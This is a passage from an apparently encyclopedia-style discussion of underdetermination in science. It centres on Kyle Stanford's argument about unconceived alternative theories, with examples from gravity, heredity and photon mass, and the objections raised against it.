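Changing the auxiliaries cannot separate T′ from T, because T′ is defined as having the same observable consequences as T, whatever they turn out to be. But T′ explains nothing. It is only the claim that some other theory with those consequences is true, so its credibility depends on whether a serious theory of that kind is likely to exist, which is the question at issue. T″ resembles Descartes's suggestion that a demon might be deceiving us about everything. If that is a reason for doubt, it applies to tables and chairs as much as to electrons, so it is not a special problem for science.

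### Theories nobody has thought of

Kyle Stanford, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry on underdetermination, thinks that the search for perfectly equivalent theories is a distraction. Scientists have a problem if their current evidence supports a rival about as well as it supports the theory they believe, even if future evidence could separate the two. The rival may be a theory nobody has thought of. Duhem made a similar point about crucial experiments, and the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill wrote that besides the hypotheses people consider, there are probably "a thousand more which are equally possible".

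Stanford's evidence is historical. Physicists moved from Aristotle's mechanics to Descartes's, then to Newton's and then to Einstein's. Stanford argues that at each stage the available evidence also supported the later theories, which nobody had yet imagined. In 1850, for example, 65 years before Einstein completed general relativity, nearly everything astronomers knew about the planets fitted that theory as well as it fitted Newton's.

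Stanford's book *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) concentrates on theories of heredity. Charles Darwin supposed that every part of the body gives off tiny particles, which gather in the reproductive organs and produce similar parts in the offspring. Stanford argues that it never occurred to Darwin, even as an idea to reject, that parents and children might resemble each other because both developed from the same inherited material. Since scientists have so often missed serious alternatives, Stanford concludes that they are probably missing some now.

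Physicists can sometimes deliberately construct neglected rivals to a theory. Pitts (2017), in *Underconsideration in Space-time and Particle Physics*, describes a method that starts with a theory in which some quantity is zero and considers versions in which it is very small. In the standard theory of light, for example, photons have no mass. Experiments have shown that any mass they do have is less than about 10⁻¹⁸ electronvolts, roughly two trillion-trillionths of the electron's. A more precise experiment could rule out any particular mass, but smaller ones would always remain. Even a mass too small to detect would matter to physicists, because a theory in which photons have mass lacks one of the standard theory's basic symmetries.

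The main objection to Stanford is that past scientists' failure to find alternative theories may be a poor guide to the present. Michael Devitt argued in 2011 that scientific methods have improved, so scientists may now be better at finding them. Stanford has replied that peer review and dependence on large grants may discourage radical ideas. Neither effect is easy to measure. The historical record also varies between subjects. Physicists have replaced their account of gravity more than once, but biologists have had no reason to replace William Harvey's 1628 claim that blood circulates.

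A theory can also be badly wrong about causes and still be nearly right about what people observe. General relativity predicts that the point in the Earth's orbit closest to the Sun advances only about 3.8 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts. An astronomer in 1850 who believed in Newton's gravitational force was mistaken about what keeps the Earth in its orbit, but could still use the theory to predict the Earth's position accurately. Stanford's argument therefore gives more reason to doubt fundamental theories' claims about hidden causes than to doubt the kinds of prediction they have already got right.
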